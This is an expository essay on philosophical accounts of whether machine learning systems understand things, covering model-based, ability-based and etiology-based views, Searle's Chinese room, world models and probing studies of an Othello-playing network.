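# Model-Based, Ability-Based and Etiology-Based Accounts of Understanding in Machine Learning Systems

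## What it means to ask whether a machine understands

Philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists ask whether computer systems, especially those that learn from data, understand anything, such as a language, the scene in a photograph, a law of physics or a person. They disagree partly about what the systems can do and partly about what "understand" means. Two people can accept every test result for a chatbot and still disagree about whether it understands English, because one means that the right sort of thing goes on inside it and the other means that it can do what English speakers do. A third may want to know where the chatbot got its abilities before deciding.

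The review *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) puts the question in the form "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is the target of understanding. "Do large language models understand language?" covers several questions of this form. S might be the whole class of such models, one particular model, or that model with internet access. T might be the meanings of words or English syntax. A "no" for one pair doesn't settle the answer for any other. The relevant notion of understanding may also change with the target, since understanding a programming language is plausibly different from understanding a person.

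### What goes on in a trained system

Most current AI systems are neural networks. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) describe such a network as layers of simple connected units that pass information from one layer to the next. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. An algorithm, not a person, sets the weights during training. It runs the network on examples, measures its mistakes and adjusts the weights to reduce them, repeating these steps a very large number of times.

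A network's weights hold whatever it has retained from training, and they normally stay fixed afterwards. Its internal activity, meaning the values its units take on in response to an input, changes from one input to the next.

A large language model is a neural network that processes text in pieces called tokens. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a list of numbers, which its layers then revise based on the tokens before it. The numbers for "bat" may at first represent features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" appeared earlier. The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Next-token prediction, the main form of training, adjusts the model's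 weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers then train the model further on human ratings of its answers and on problems with checkable solutions.

Keller and Eisenmann argue that a simple training objective doesn't show that a system contains only statistics about which words follow which. They point out that evolution's "objectives" are as simple as staying alive and reproducing, and animals have come to defend territory and form social bonds as a result. The analogy leaves room for complicated processing inside a language model, but establishing that a particular model has it requires examining that model.

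The training distribution is the range and frequency of the cases a system learned from. Generalisation is success on cases that were not in the training data. Suppose a network learns from records of heavy objects falling on Earth for between one and five seconds. If it correctly predicts a fall of 2.37 seconds, and no such fall was in the records, it has generalised, though only to a case much like those in the records. A fall on the Moon is out of distribution, meaning that it is unlike anything in the records. Researchers often treat failures to generalise as failures of understanding, for example when an image classifier mislabels a familiar object because it was photographed from an odd angle.

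### Four levels of system

Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels at which one can specify S, and they give a human counterpart for each.

| Level | What S includes | Question about a machine | Question about humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base system | A technique or network design, before anyone trains an instance of it | Do transformer-based language models understand language? | Do humans, as a species, understand language? |
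| Trained system | One or more base systems after training, now frozen | Does GPT-3.5 understand English? | Do graduates of a certain language institute understand English? |
| Embedded system | A trained system with resources it draws on while running | Does GPT-4 understand logic problems, with a human prompting it to work in steps? | Do graduates with pencil and paper understand first-order logic? |
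| Distributed system | Trained systems and resources, taken as one unit | Do GPT-4 and the human, as a unit, understand logic problems? | Does the scientific community understand consciousness? |

(The transformer is the network design behind current language models.) The last two levels, embedded and distributed, can have exactly the same parts, but they differ in what is said to understand. At the embedded level, the question is whether the model understands with some help, while at the distributed level the whole may understand even if none of its members does.

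These distinctions matter in ordinary use because people rarely talk to a bare model. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly lists tools, retrieval and external memory among the things that shape a deployed product's behaviour. If ChatGPT answers a question about this morning's news by searching the web, its success is evidence about the embedded system but provides little evidence about what the trained model contained. The boundaries can also be unclear. Chen and colleagues note that some products presented as one trained system route queries among several, and that outsiders may then be limited to whatever level they can observe.

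### A table and a formula

Even with S and T fixed, people can disagree about the verdict. Chen and colleagues show this with two imaginary programs. Each takes a number of seconds as input and returns the distance an object falls in that time. The first, LOOK-UP, contains a table of observed falls and returns the entry that matches the input. The second, EQUATION, computes the distance from Newton's physics:

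d = ½ × g × t²

Here d is the distance in metres, t is the time in seconds, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.81 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface. For 1 second the formula gives ½ × 9.81 × 1, or 4.9 metres. For 2 seconds it gives ½ × 9.81 × 4, or 19.6 metres, and for 2.5 seconds ½ × 9.81 × 6.25, or 30.7 metres.

On one test, LOOK-UP answers 83% of the questions correctly and EQUATION only 76%. EQUATION does worse because its formula ignores air resistance. If a real ball falls 19.1 metres in 2 seconds and the table contains that measurement, LOOK-UP correctly returns 19.1, while EQUATION returns 19.6 and may be marked wrong.

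Suppose that the table has entries for 2 and 3 seconds but none for 2.5. LOOK-UP has nothing to return, while EQUATION gives 30.7 metres as before. A programmer could patch the table so that it averages the two neighbouring entries, but with the formula's values (19.6 and 44.1) the average is 31.9 metres, which is 1.2 metres too far. The error arises because distance grows with the square of the time, and averaging is accurate only if it grows in a straight line. The patched program is also no longer a mere table, since it now contains an incorrect rule relating time to distance.

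The 83% therefore depends heavily on which times the test includes. If the test included only missing times, the unpatched LOOK-UP would score zero, and EQUATION would still be right wherever air resistance is negligible.

Chen and colleagues describe two scientists who agree on all of these facts but disagree about which program understands falling objects better. Dr Benchmark holds that test performance is at least part of what understanding is, and therefore prefers LOOK-UP, which scored 83%. Dr Decode prefers EQUATION because the formula inside it captures something about the process that produced the data, while LOOK-UP's table contains this only implicitly, if at all. Dr Decode considers test scores at best an indirect sign of understanding.

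Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode disagree about whether a test score *constitutes* understanding or is only *evidence for* it. A high thermometer reading is evidence of a fever, but the fever itself is the raised body temperature, so a broken thermometer can indicate a fever that isn't there. Dr Benchmark treats the score as something like the temperature, and Dr Decode treats it as the reading. More testing will not resolve their disagreement, because they disagree about what the tests measure.

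Someone who cares about performance need not side with Dr Benchmark. Researchers almost always want to know whether a system has some ability wider than answering the items on a test, such as predicting falls in general, and a finite set of answers is only evidence for that too. Someone who thinks understanding consists in this wider ability will count the missing 2.5 seconds against LOOK-UP, and so may agree with Dr Decode's verdict for a different reason.

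Inferring understanding from test performance usually works with people, so it is easy to overlook that it is an inference. Examiners treat a high mark on the bar exam as good evidence that a law graduate understands the law, because people who score well also tend to have the relevant knowledge, abilities and experience. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4, a model from 2023, could score within the top 10%. A model with that mark may lack the knowledge, abilities and experience that normally accompany it in a person, and we can't tell which of these matter without an account of what legal understanding is.

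### Grasping how things hang together

Philosophers start from the shared idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected, though their accounts soon diverge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) contrasts this with knowledge, which can come in isolated pieces. A person can know that it is raining by opening their eyes, with no idea why it is raining or when it will stop. Understanding even a small event, such as a coffee cup spilling, involves connecting it with something else, such as a knee that jostled the table.

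"Grasp" is a metaphor, and one influential interpretation, from the philosopher James Woodward, is the ability to answer "what if things had been different?" questions. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and anticipate whether and how a change in one part will affect the others.

One such question is how far the object would have fallen in 2 seconds on the Moon, where g is about 1.62 m/s². Changing the value of g in EQUATION gives the answer, 3.2 metres. LOOK-UP has no such value to change, because nothing in its table represents gravity separately from the distances. EQUATION itself, though, takes only a time as input, so a person has to change g inside the program. Whether the program can answer the question alone, or only together with that person, is again a question about S.

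EQUATION also raises a difficulty about truth, because its formula is false of any object that falls through air. Some philosophers hold that the representations that make up a person's understanding must be accurate. Others reply that science contains many helpful falsehoods, such as frictionless planes. The first group can answer that an idealisation helps in spite of its inaccuracies, not because of them. On either view, a model that leaves things out, as EQUATION does, can still be of some use to understanding.

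Most writers accept that understanding comes in degrees, including the philosopher John Searle, who denies that computers understand anything merely by running programs. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), Searle reports that he understands stories in English, stories in French less well, stories in German less well still, and stories in Chinese not at all. He insists only that there are clear cases of understanding and clear cases of its absence, and he counts his car and his adding machine among the latter. But people disagree about what one system has more of when it understands more than another.

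### Three families of account

On a *model-based account*, a system understands something because of its representations, algorithms or other internal properties. EQUATION does better than LOOK-UP on such an account because it contains an explicit representation of how distance depends on time. Test scores can only be evidence that a system has the right internal properties.

On an *ability-based account*, understanding consists in what a system can do, regardless of how it works inside. EQUATION may still understand more than LOOK-UP, but here the reason is that it succeeds at 2.5 seconds and LOOK-UP does not. If the two programs had all the same abilities, they would understand equally well on this account.

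The third family adds a condition to either of the other accounts, and nobody in it proposes that history is enough by itself. This *etiology-based requirement* ("etiology" means cause or origin) is that the internal structure or the ability must have been caused by, or connected to, the target in the right way. A table that somebody filled in by dropping objects and measuring the falls has a direct link to falling objects, which a table would lack if a random number generator had produced the same entries by coincidence. Chen and colleagues think that a direct link might justify saying that LOOK-UP understands something, though something much narrower than gravity.

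A person can also combine these views, for example by demanding both an internal model and the abilities that go with it.

### The Chinese room

Searle's argument is the most famous attempt to show that right answers are not enough for understanding. He aimed it at programs by the computer scientist Roger Schank that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Schank's programs could answer questions such as whether the man ate the hamburger, even when the story didn't say, and enthusiasts concluded that the machine literally understood the story.

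Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out when certain others come in, and he identifies the symbols purely by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call what comes in "stories" and "questions", and what he hands out "answers". The answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of them. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

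Chen and colleagues liken the man in the room to LOOK-UP. The comparison is natural but understates Searle's claim, because his rule book can be any program. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that works from stored tables, which is a closer match for LOOK-UP. If Searle's argument succeeds, it also counts against EQUATION and every model-based account on which having the right program is sufficient for understanding. Searle himself holds that understanding depends on causal powers of the brain that no program supplies by itself.

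Searle first considers the *systems reply*. Its defenders agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but they argue that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system does understand. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese, so the system, being just a part of him, couldn't understand it either.

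That last step is open to doubt, because it requires that the man understand whatever a process in his head understands. John McCarthy (1980), one of the founders of AI research, denies this in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*. He calls the man Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out in his head Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Mr. Hyde does not understand Chinese, but McCarthy maintains that Dr. Jekyll does, provided the process meets certain other conditions for understanding. A letter in The New York Review of Books adds that Searle's talk of a person plus "bits of paper" makes the whole system sound hardly different from the person alone, although the systems reply depends on distinguishing those two levels.

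Searle replies, fairly, that the only reason anyone has offered for crediting the process with understanding is that it runs the right program and gives the right answers, and whether that suffices is what is in dispute. The man knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese process only follows one squiggle with another. The dispute is therefore partly about whether S is the man or the larger system, and partly about what understanding consists in, which changing S does not resolve.

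Most philosophers agree with Searle about the Chinese room. Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* collected the views of 1785 English-speaking philosophers on a hundred questions. SelfAwarePatterns' *what philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021) reports that 67% said the room does not understand Chinese and 18% said it does. That is a strong majority for a philosophical question, but the figures don't show which account of understanding the respondents had in mind.

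### Subjective experience

The Chinese room may be persuasive partly because we imagine what it is like to be inside it. The man with the rule book lacks a Chinese speaker's experience of following a conversation. This suggests a fourth candidate, which Chen and colleagues call a phenomenology-based requirement, that a system understands some targets only if it has the relevant feelings or subjective experiences. They quote the philosopher Stephen Turner on a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is, meaning that the girl has not felt it. Similarly, truly understanding a grieving person plausibly takes some sense of what grief is like.

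The usual objection is that feeling you understand something is a poor guide to whether you do. People often feel that they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, then get it badly wrong when they try to explain it. The philosopher Henk de Regt concludes that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. This objection works well against the "aha!" feeling, but it doesn't apply to love and grief, where the experience is part of what is to be understood.

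Whether an AI system has experiences is a separate question from whether it understands, and there is no widely accepted theory or measure of subjective experience. Studying the internal workings of language models doesn't resolve this problem. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is raw subjective experience, from access consciousness, which is the information available to a system for reasoning and report. Its findings are arguably evidence for a form of access consciousness, but they don't directly address phenomenal consciousness.

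One can compare the other accounts without settling whether understanding requires experience. Like an etiology-based requirement, a requirement of experience can be added to a model-based or ability-based account, and it doesn't by itself help to choose between them. For instance, it doesn't readily explain the difference between LOOK-UP and EQUATION. Experience may also matter only as a way of acquiring understanding. Perhaps nobody can build an adequate internal model of love without having felt it, but the understanding would still consist in the model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* draws a related distinction between functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, and the embodied, experiential kind that humans have, and denies language models only the second. Someone who thinks that all understanding requires experience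 can treat any "yes" from the other accounts as conditional on the machine having experience.

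## Model-based accounts and the internal structure they require

Every program has some internal structure, and even LOOK-UP has its table, so a model-based account must specify which internal properties amount to understanding. Chen and colleagues consider this a major challenge for all model-based accounts, along with reliably telling whether a system has those properties. The older answers come from philosophers and psychologists writing about people, and they need some adjustment to fit machines.

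### Knowing what depends on what

Many philosophers treat understanding as a kind of knowledge. Jaegwon Kim argued that having an explanation means knowing what depends on what, and Michael Strevens holds that someone understands a phenomenon when they grasp a correct explanation of it. On this view, someone who understands why a kettle is boiling knows that the boiling depends on the heat and that the heat depends on the electric current.

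But philosophers usually take knowledge to require true belief, and they disagree about whether any current AI system has beliefs. If none does, the account rules them all out, regardless of their internal structure. Chen and colleagues suggest requiring only that the machine internally represent the same causal or explanatory facts, not that it believe them.

A neural network rarely stores such facts as sentences, so a notion of knowledge that doesn't require sentences is useful. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, borrows one from the philosopher Martin Davies, who called it tacit knowledge. Imagine a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers fit the rule "pointy ears mean cat", but if every cat in the pictures also has slit pupils, they fit "slit pupils mean cat" equally well. The network tacitly knows the ear rule only if that rule describes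 a structure inside it that causes its answers. Davies denied that neural networks could have tacit knowledge, but Budding argues that language models can, and that preliminary evidence suggests some do.

Psychologists more often talk of mental models and intuitive theories. A mental model is an internal stand-in for something that a person can use to simulate what will happen, such as which way a stack of plates will topple. An intuitive theory is a set of everyday assumptions about how some part of the world works, such as that unsupported objects fall. Neither has to be in words. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) describes a physicist whose brain anticipates the path of a ball they are catching, and counts this as real understanding even though the physicist solves no equations.

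The closest equivalent in AI research is the world model. The cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul define world models as "structure-preserving, behaviorally efficacious representations" of real things, relations and processes. A world model of an epidemic, for example, might preserve who lives near whom and who can infect whom. Some people use the term more loosely. Gupta and Pruthi (2026) note in *Beyond World Models* that video generators are called world models because their videos appear to obey physical laws, which doesn't establish that anything inside them keeps track of objects. Yildirim and Paul's stricter definition requires that the internal structure match relevant structure in the world and that the system use it to produce its outputs.

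### Matching structure

The first part can be stated exactly. Let m be an internal state of the system, and let update(m, a) be the internal state that follows m after an action a. Let next(w, a) be the state of the world that follows w after the same action. A mapping h pairs each internal state with the world state it stands for. It preserves transitions when, for every m and every a,

h(update(m, a)) = next(h(m), a)

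In words, updating the internal state and then translating it gives the same result as translating it first and then acting in the world.

In a simple example, a tram line runs in a loop through four stops: Airport, Bridge, Castle and Docks. A passenger can ride one stop forward or one stop back. A program called LOOP has four internal states, 0 to 3, which h maps to the stops in that order. LOOP adds 1 for a ride forward and subtracts 1 for a ride back, wrapping around between 3 and 0. For a ride forward from Docks, update(3, forward) is 0 and h(0) is Airport, which is where the tram goes. LOOP passes all eight such checks, one for each combination of stop and action.

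A faulty version might treat the line as ending at Airport and Docks, and stay put when told to go past either end. It would fail two of the eight checks. It would be right about any journey that avoids the missing link, but it would send a passenger from Airport to Docks three stops forward instead of one stop back.

Whether the faulty version still has a model of the line depends on how much error we tolerate. For separate stops, we could limit the share of checks that may fail. For a quantity such as position in metres, we could limit the gap between the two sides of the equation.

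The condition mentions only single steps, but it covers longer journeys too. For two actions a and b, applying it twice gives

h(update(update(m, a), b)) = next(h(update(m, a)), b) = next(next(h(m), a), b)

So a model that matches exactly is right about journeys of any length. If the match is only approximate, errors can build up, and a model that is off by one metre at each step may be off by 100 metres after 100 steps.

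Williams (2025) explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that the pattern of relations has to match, but the relations themselves can be of different types. No part of LOOP, for instance, is shaped like a loop. Rats have neurons called place cells, each of which is most active in one familiar location. Cells for neighbouring locations excite each other strongly, so strength of excitation in the brain corresponds to nearness in the world. The mapping can also leave things out. LOOP has no state for the colour of the trams, and a version that also recorded the direction of travel could have several internal states for one stop.

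### Structure that is cheap or idle

This condition is far too easy to meet. Suppose a passenger boards at Airport and says "forward" or "back" into a voice recorder on each ride. Let m be the whole recording so far, let update add the latest word, and let h pair each recording with the stop those rides lead to. The equation holds exactly for every journey. But the recorder plainly doesn't understand the tram line, because all the information about the line's layout is in h, and we put it there by working out the journeys ourselves.

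Williams points out that structural correspondences are everywhere, so if correspondence alone were enough for representation, almost anything would represent almost anything. The usual remedy is to require that the system also *exploits* the correspondence. Following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, Williams divides this requirement into two questions.

One question is whether processing in the system is causally sensitive to the internal relations. Shea gives the example of neurons that differ slightly in colour, where the colours happen to mirror some pattern in the environment. The colours represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to them. The recorder fails similarly. The recordings "Forward, forward, forward" and "back" both lead from Airport to Docks, but nothing in the recorder treats them alike.

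The other question is whether the system's success depends on how well its structure matches this particular target. Distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. The frog's brain may well be sensitive to the distances between its own activity patterns, but their match with the asteroids doesn't help explain how the frog catches flies.

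Language models raise a more realistic version of this problem. A model's internal states for colour words might match the similarities among colours only because they match the statistics of colour words, which themselves reflect those similarities. To decide which match explains the model's success, we have to know what counts as success for the model, and Williams uses its training history to determine that.

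Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that are together enough for an internal state R to represent a feature z. R must carry information about z, the system must be able to exploit that information, doing so must enable robust behaviour related to z, and R must play a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. "Information" has its technical sense here, the amount by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about z:

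I(z, R) = H(z) − H(z | R)

H(z) is the uncertainty about z, and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. If a passenger is equally likely to be at any of the four tram stops, H(z) is 2 bits. LOOP's state determines the stop, so it carries all 2 bits. A state that only separated Airport and Bridge from Castle and Docks would carry 1 bit.

Yetman disagrees with Shea that representation requires successful behaviour. Someone who always reads a map of Toronto with the compass reversed will reliably get lost, but they still have a map. Yetman therefore requires only that behaviour be *robust*, meaning that small changes in conditions don't disturb it, whether or not it succeeds. This seems right about representation, but it is less clear that it carries over to understanding, a question Yetman leaves open. The person with the reversed compass represents the city's streets but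 doesn't seem to understand how to get around them, so a model-based account of understanding probably needs Shea's stronger condition.

Requiring exploitation also deals with unused representations. Chen and colleagues imagine someone who commonly misapplies Newton's law of gravitation, although researchers find that their brain encodes information corresponding to it. We would hesitate to say that this person understands the law, and the exploitation requirement supports that hesitation, because the encoded law isn't guiding their answers.

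I think this makes a model-based account only partly ability-based. Behaviour now helps determine which internal structures count, but behaviour would still not be enough without them.

### Freeborn's four conditions

Freeborn combines structure and use in a definition of "systematic understanding", which he offers as a tool for settling disputes about machines and not as an analysis of the everyday word. A system S systematically understands a property p of a target T to the extent that:

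1. S contains a part, M, that works as an adequate model of some aspect of T.
2. M tracks p systematically, without memorising it.
3. Bridge principles connect the terms of M to those of T.
4. S can use M to derive p, at least approximately.

"Adequate" in the first condition means good enough for the purpose at hand. At a minimum, M must predict p accurately enough, and must do so because it tracks features of the target.

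For the second condition, suppose that a ticket allows at most ten rides. A program called JOURNEYS stores the final stop for every starting point and every sequence of one to ten rides, which takes 4 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 8,184 entries. LOOP gets the same answers by chaining together eight one-stop transitions. Freeborn describes the difference in terms of compression. A hypothesis H compresses a body of data D when

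L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

where L is the length of the shortest description, in bits. Naming one of four stops takes 2 bits, so listing the 8,184 answers takes 16,368 bits. LOOP's eight transitions take 16 bits, plus a short instruction for chaining them, and leave no errors to correct. JOURNEYS achieves no compression at all, which is Freeborn's mark of pure memorisation.

Compression isn't sufficient, because a system can compress the wrong thing. An image classifier, for example, may rely on backgrounds that happened to appear with certain animals in its training pictures. Freeborn also requires that predictions stay roughly the same when features irrelevant to p change, such as the lighting in a photograph.

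Bridge principles are the fixed routines that link the model to its target. For LOOP, they might turn a satellite position into one of the four states, and a state back into the name of a stop. Freeborn requires them to be in place when the system goes into use and to run automatically. This excludes the voice recorder, whose h we made up afterwards. It also means the system that understands is often a network together with its input and output routines, rather than the network alone.

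The fourth condition rules out cases in which something outside the network derives p. For example, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads information out of a network's internal activity. If the probe recovers p, that is evidence that the network carries information about p, but the probe's output isn't the network's own prediction.

Freeborn's account is better described as a hybrid of model-based and ability-based views. Deriving p is something the system *does*, and Freeborn says he means to preserve some core insights of ability-based views. But on his account, as on model-based ones, JOURNEYS doesn't qualify as understanding, even though it predicts perfectly within its range.

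### Concepts, facts and principles

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) also require internal organisation, but distinguish kinds of understanding by what that organisation connects.

Conceptual understanding connects the different appearances of one thing. On this account, a network has conceptual understanding of the Golden Gate Bridge when a single internal feature, described as a direction in the space of the network's possible activity, responds to the bridge whether the input names, describes or pictures it. Factual understanding, also called "state-of-the-world" understanding, connects features in ways that depend on how the world happens to be, as when a network links Marie Curie with being a physicist. Training may fix these links, or the network may update them as it goes, for example to follow a game in progress. Principled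 understanding connects many facts through a rule. It requires a circuit, a set of components that together carry out a procedure, to work out the answers instead of recalling them.

On the tram line, recognising "Airport", "Flughafen" and a picture of a plane as the same stop requires conceptual understanding. Someone could know every stop and every connection, including the fact that Bridge comes after Airport, without ever noticing the principle that riding k stops forward always ends in the same place as riding 4 − k stops back.

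The factual kind is the hardest to accept as understanding, because a single link between Marie Curie and physics looks more like an isolated piece of knowledge. Beckmann and Queloz can answer that the link, unlike an entry in a table, joins two features that each already unify many descriptions. Their case is stronger when the facts form a system, such as the positions of all the pieces on a board.

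### The argument from matching outputs

Why think that understanding requires any of this structure? The main argument runs as follows.

1. Two systems can give the same outputs over some range of cases.
2. One of them can still understand the target better than the other.
3. If understanding consisted in giving the right outputs over that range, systems with the same outputs would understand equally well.
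4. So understanding does not consist in giving the right outputs over that range.

LOOP and JOURNEYS agree on every journey of up to ten rides, which establishes the first premise. The third premise just spells out what "consisted in" means, so only the second remains to be examined.

If the range is limited, a defender of an ability-based account can accept the whole argument and still prefer LOOP for its wider ability, since it could also handle an eleventh ride. The argument threatens their view only if it covers everything the two systems could ever do. The second premise is then that one system can understand better than another even though they would behave identically in every possible case. The defender should reject this premise. They can explain its appeal by saying that the tables we actually encounter always fail in some case, and we find it hard to imagine one that doesn't.

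Defenders of the premise can point to how the two programs are organised. Suppose the track between Castle and Docks closes. Correcting LOOP then means changing two of its eight transitions, while correcting JOURNEYS means changing 6,974 of its 8,184 entries, because that many stored journeys cross the closed section. A small change in the world corresponds to a small change in LOOP, which suggests that LOOP captures how the line is put together. The opponent will reply that this difference matters only to the programmer, unless LOOP can correct itself and JOURNEYS can't, in which case the programs differ in ability and so in behaviour after all.

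So the argument mainly persuades people who already feel that a perfect table would be missing something. Even for them, its conclusion is negative. Searle would accept the second premise and still deny that LOOP understands anything.

### Models that are false

Useful models are often wrong, which is awkward for an account that requires them to match the world. In an example of Freeborn's, a student predicts how many nuclei remain in a sample of radioactive barium by using the equation

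dN/dt = −λN

Here N is the number of nuclei left, t is time and λ is a constant. If the sample starts with 1,000 nuclei, the equation gives 500 after one half-life and 62.5 after four. No sample contains half a nucleus, and real nuclei decay at random, not smoothly. But the student has correctly understood that the rate of decay is proportional to the number of nuclei remaining.

The structural condition can allow for this, because it requires h to preserve only the relations that matter for the relevant property, and only within a tolerance. This makes understanding relative to a property and a purpose. EQUATION may understand how stones fall but not how feathers do. Similarly, an astronomer with an old Earth-centred model might predict where Mars will appear in the sky, and so understand something about its apparent motion, while being badly wrong about the layout of the solar system. I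 don't see this as a serious drawback, since claims about understanding need a definite target anyway. It does mean that "the network has a world model" is incomplete until someone says what the model is good enough for.

### What a world model might leave out

Gupta and Pruthi argue that understanding does not consist in having a world model, and that a system could have one and still lack human-level understanding. They don't claim that AI systems can't understand. They take world models to be representations that track objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They present three cases.

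Douglas Hofstadter imagined a computer made of dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. An operator sets up 641 dominoes as the input and topples the first. If the machine finds a divisor, a certain row falls. For 641, that row stays standing. A system that tracked every domino could explain this by the fact that none of the row's neighbours fell, and could trace the cause back step by step, but it would miss the better explanation, which is that 641 is prime.

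One reply is to add the state "the input is prime" to the model. Gupta and Pruthi respond that this would make the world-model framework less explanatory and harder to falsify. They would be right if anyone could add abstract states at will, but the exploitation condition limits which ones count. A system that used this state could predict that the row will also stay standing for 643, another prime, without simulating any dominoes. Researchers could test whether the system uses the state by altering it and checking whether the prediction changes.

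Their second case is mathematical proof. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes by supposing that a finite list contained them all, multiplying them together and adding 1. A system could verify each step without seeing why anyone would form that number. The number is useful because it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list, so its own prime factors must be missing from the list. Henri Poincaré observed that most people don't feel they have understood a proof until they see why its steps come in that order. This case is harder to answer by adding a state, because the step-by-step model leaves out the purpose of the steps. A defender would have to include the proof's strategy in the model, which would make "world model" mean something much broader than a record of objects and their changes.

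The third case comes from Karl Popper. Niels Bohr proposed that electrons can occupy only certain orbits around an atom's nucleus, and emit light when they jump from an outer orbit to an inner one. Someone could picture all of this without knowing that Bohr was trying to explain why atoms emit light only at certain sharp frequencies. For Popper, that person doesn't understand the theory as a solution to a problem. This seems to me to change what is being understood from the atom to the scientific problem Bohr faced, so we shouldn't expect a model of the atom to be enough.

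### Deeper models

On a model-based account, one system can understand a target more deeply than another because its model is deeper. Chen and colleagues trace one version of this idea to the philosopher Philip Kitcher. In this version, one model is deeper than another if its principles are more basic and the other model's principles follow from them. Freeborn illustrates the idea with the planets. Tycho Brahe had accurate records of Mars's past positions and could fill in the gaps between them. Johannes Kepler could derive such positions from an ellipse and three laws, and Isaac Newton could derive the ellipse from a force that weakens with the square of the distance.

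Kepler's third law shows what a derivation adds. It says that the square of a planet's orbital period, P, is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun, r. For a circular orbit, Newton's theory sets the acceleration due to the Sun's gravity equal to the acceleration needed to stay on the circle:

GM/r² = 4π²r/P², and therefore P² = (4π²/GM) × r³

G is the gravitational constant and M is the mass of the Sun. Kepler's law now follows from something more general, which also shows what the constant of proportionality depends on. Replacing M with the mass of Jupiter gives the corresponding law for Jupiter's moons. According to Freeborn, Carl Friedrich Gauss went further by explaining that a field that spreads evenly from a point in three-dimensional space naturally weakens with the square of the distance.

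Freeborn argues that neural networks tend not to learn models like Newton's. His Fractured Understanding Hypothesis is that their understanding is often real but divided into pieces that work locally and don't follow from a few shared principles. The network's variables may not correspond to the natural variables of the subject. A small change to the input may switch which piece applies and abruptly change the output. Some pieces may also track regularities that hold only in the training data.

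A tram program could be fractured in this way. It might have one rule for journeys that only go forward, another rule that an even number of rides ends at either the starting stop or the one opposite, and memorised answers for many of the remaining journeys. Both rules reflect something true about the loop, but no part of the program represents the loop as a whole.

Freeborn gives three reasons to expect this. Large networks are flexible enough to hold a patchwork of rules, training improves them gradually and so tends to find local solutions first, and once the errors are small, the network has little pressure to reorganise. Adding pressure towards simplicity, such as a penalty on large weights, can produce something more unified if the subject has a simple rule to find. He presents the hypothesis as a tendency with exceptions and supports it with small worked examples and other researchers'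 findings. It is therefore unclear how far it holds for the largest current models.

Beckmann and Queloz similarly describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms. Several mechanisms of very different quality work on the same problem at once, and cruder ones may outweigh a circuit that implements the right principle. So even when researchers find a good model inside a network, they still have to check that it produced the answer in question.

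People rely on rules of thumb too, and Freeborn thinks that much human understanding, such as knowing how to walk or catch a ball, is just as piecemeal. Beckmann and Queloz see a difference, in that people can notice when a rule of thumb is misleading them and replace it with a more general principle. If they are right, a fractured model doesn't rule out understanding, but it makes success on one set of problems weaker evidence of success on the next.

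## What has been found inside trained networks

Researchers can read every weight in a trained network and record its internal activity on any input. They use this access to check whether the network contains a representation of the target and whether its answers depend on that representation. Both questions matter to a model-based account.

### The board inside an Othello network

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs across the board, which keep changing.

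Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one token, such as "E3", and the training data contained no board and no rules. On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a second copy trained only on games that avoided one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02%.

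The team then trained probes to read the board from the model's internal activity. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the activity values for each option (black, white or empty) and picks the option with the highest total. Even at the best layer, linear probes got 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% they got wrong on an untrained copy. Probes with an extra layer of processing got 1.7% wrong on the trained model and 25.4% wrong on the untrained one.

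The untrained copy is an important control because the probe learns too. A powerful enough probe could work out the board by itself from traces of the moves, and its success would then reveal little about the model. But the untrained copy also carries traces of the moves, and the same kind of probe did badly on it.

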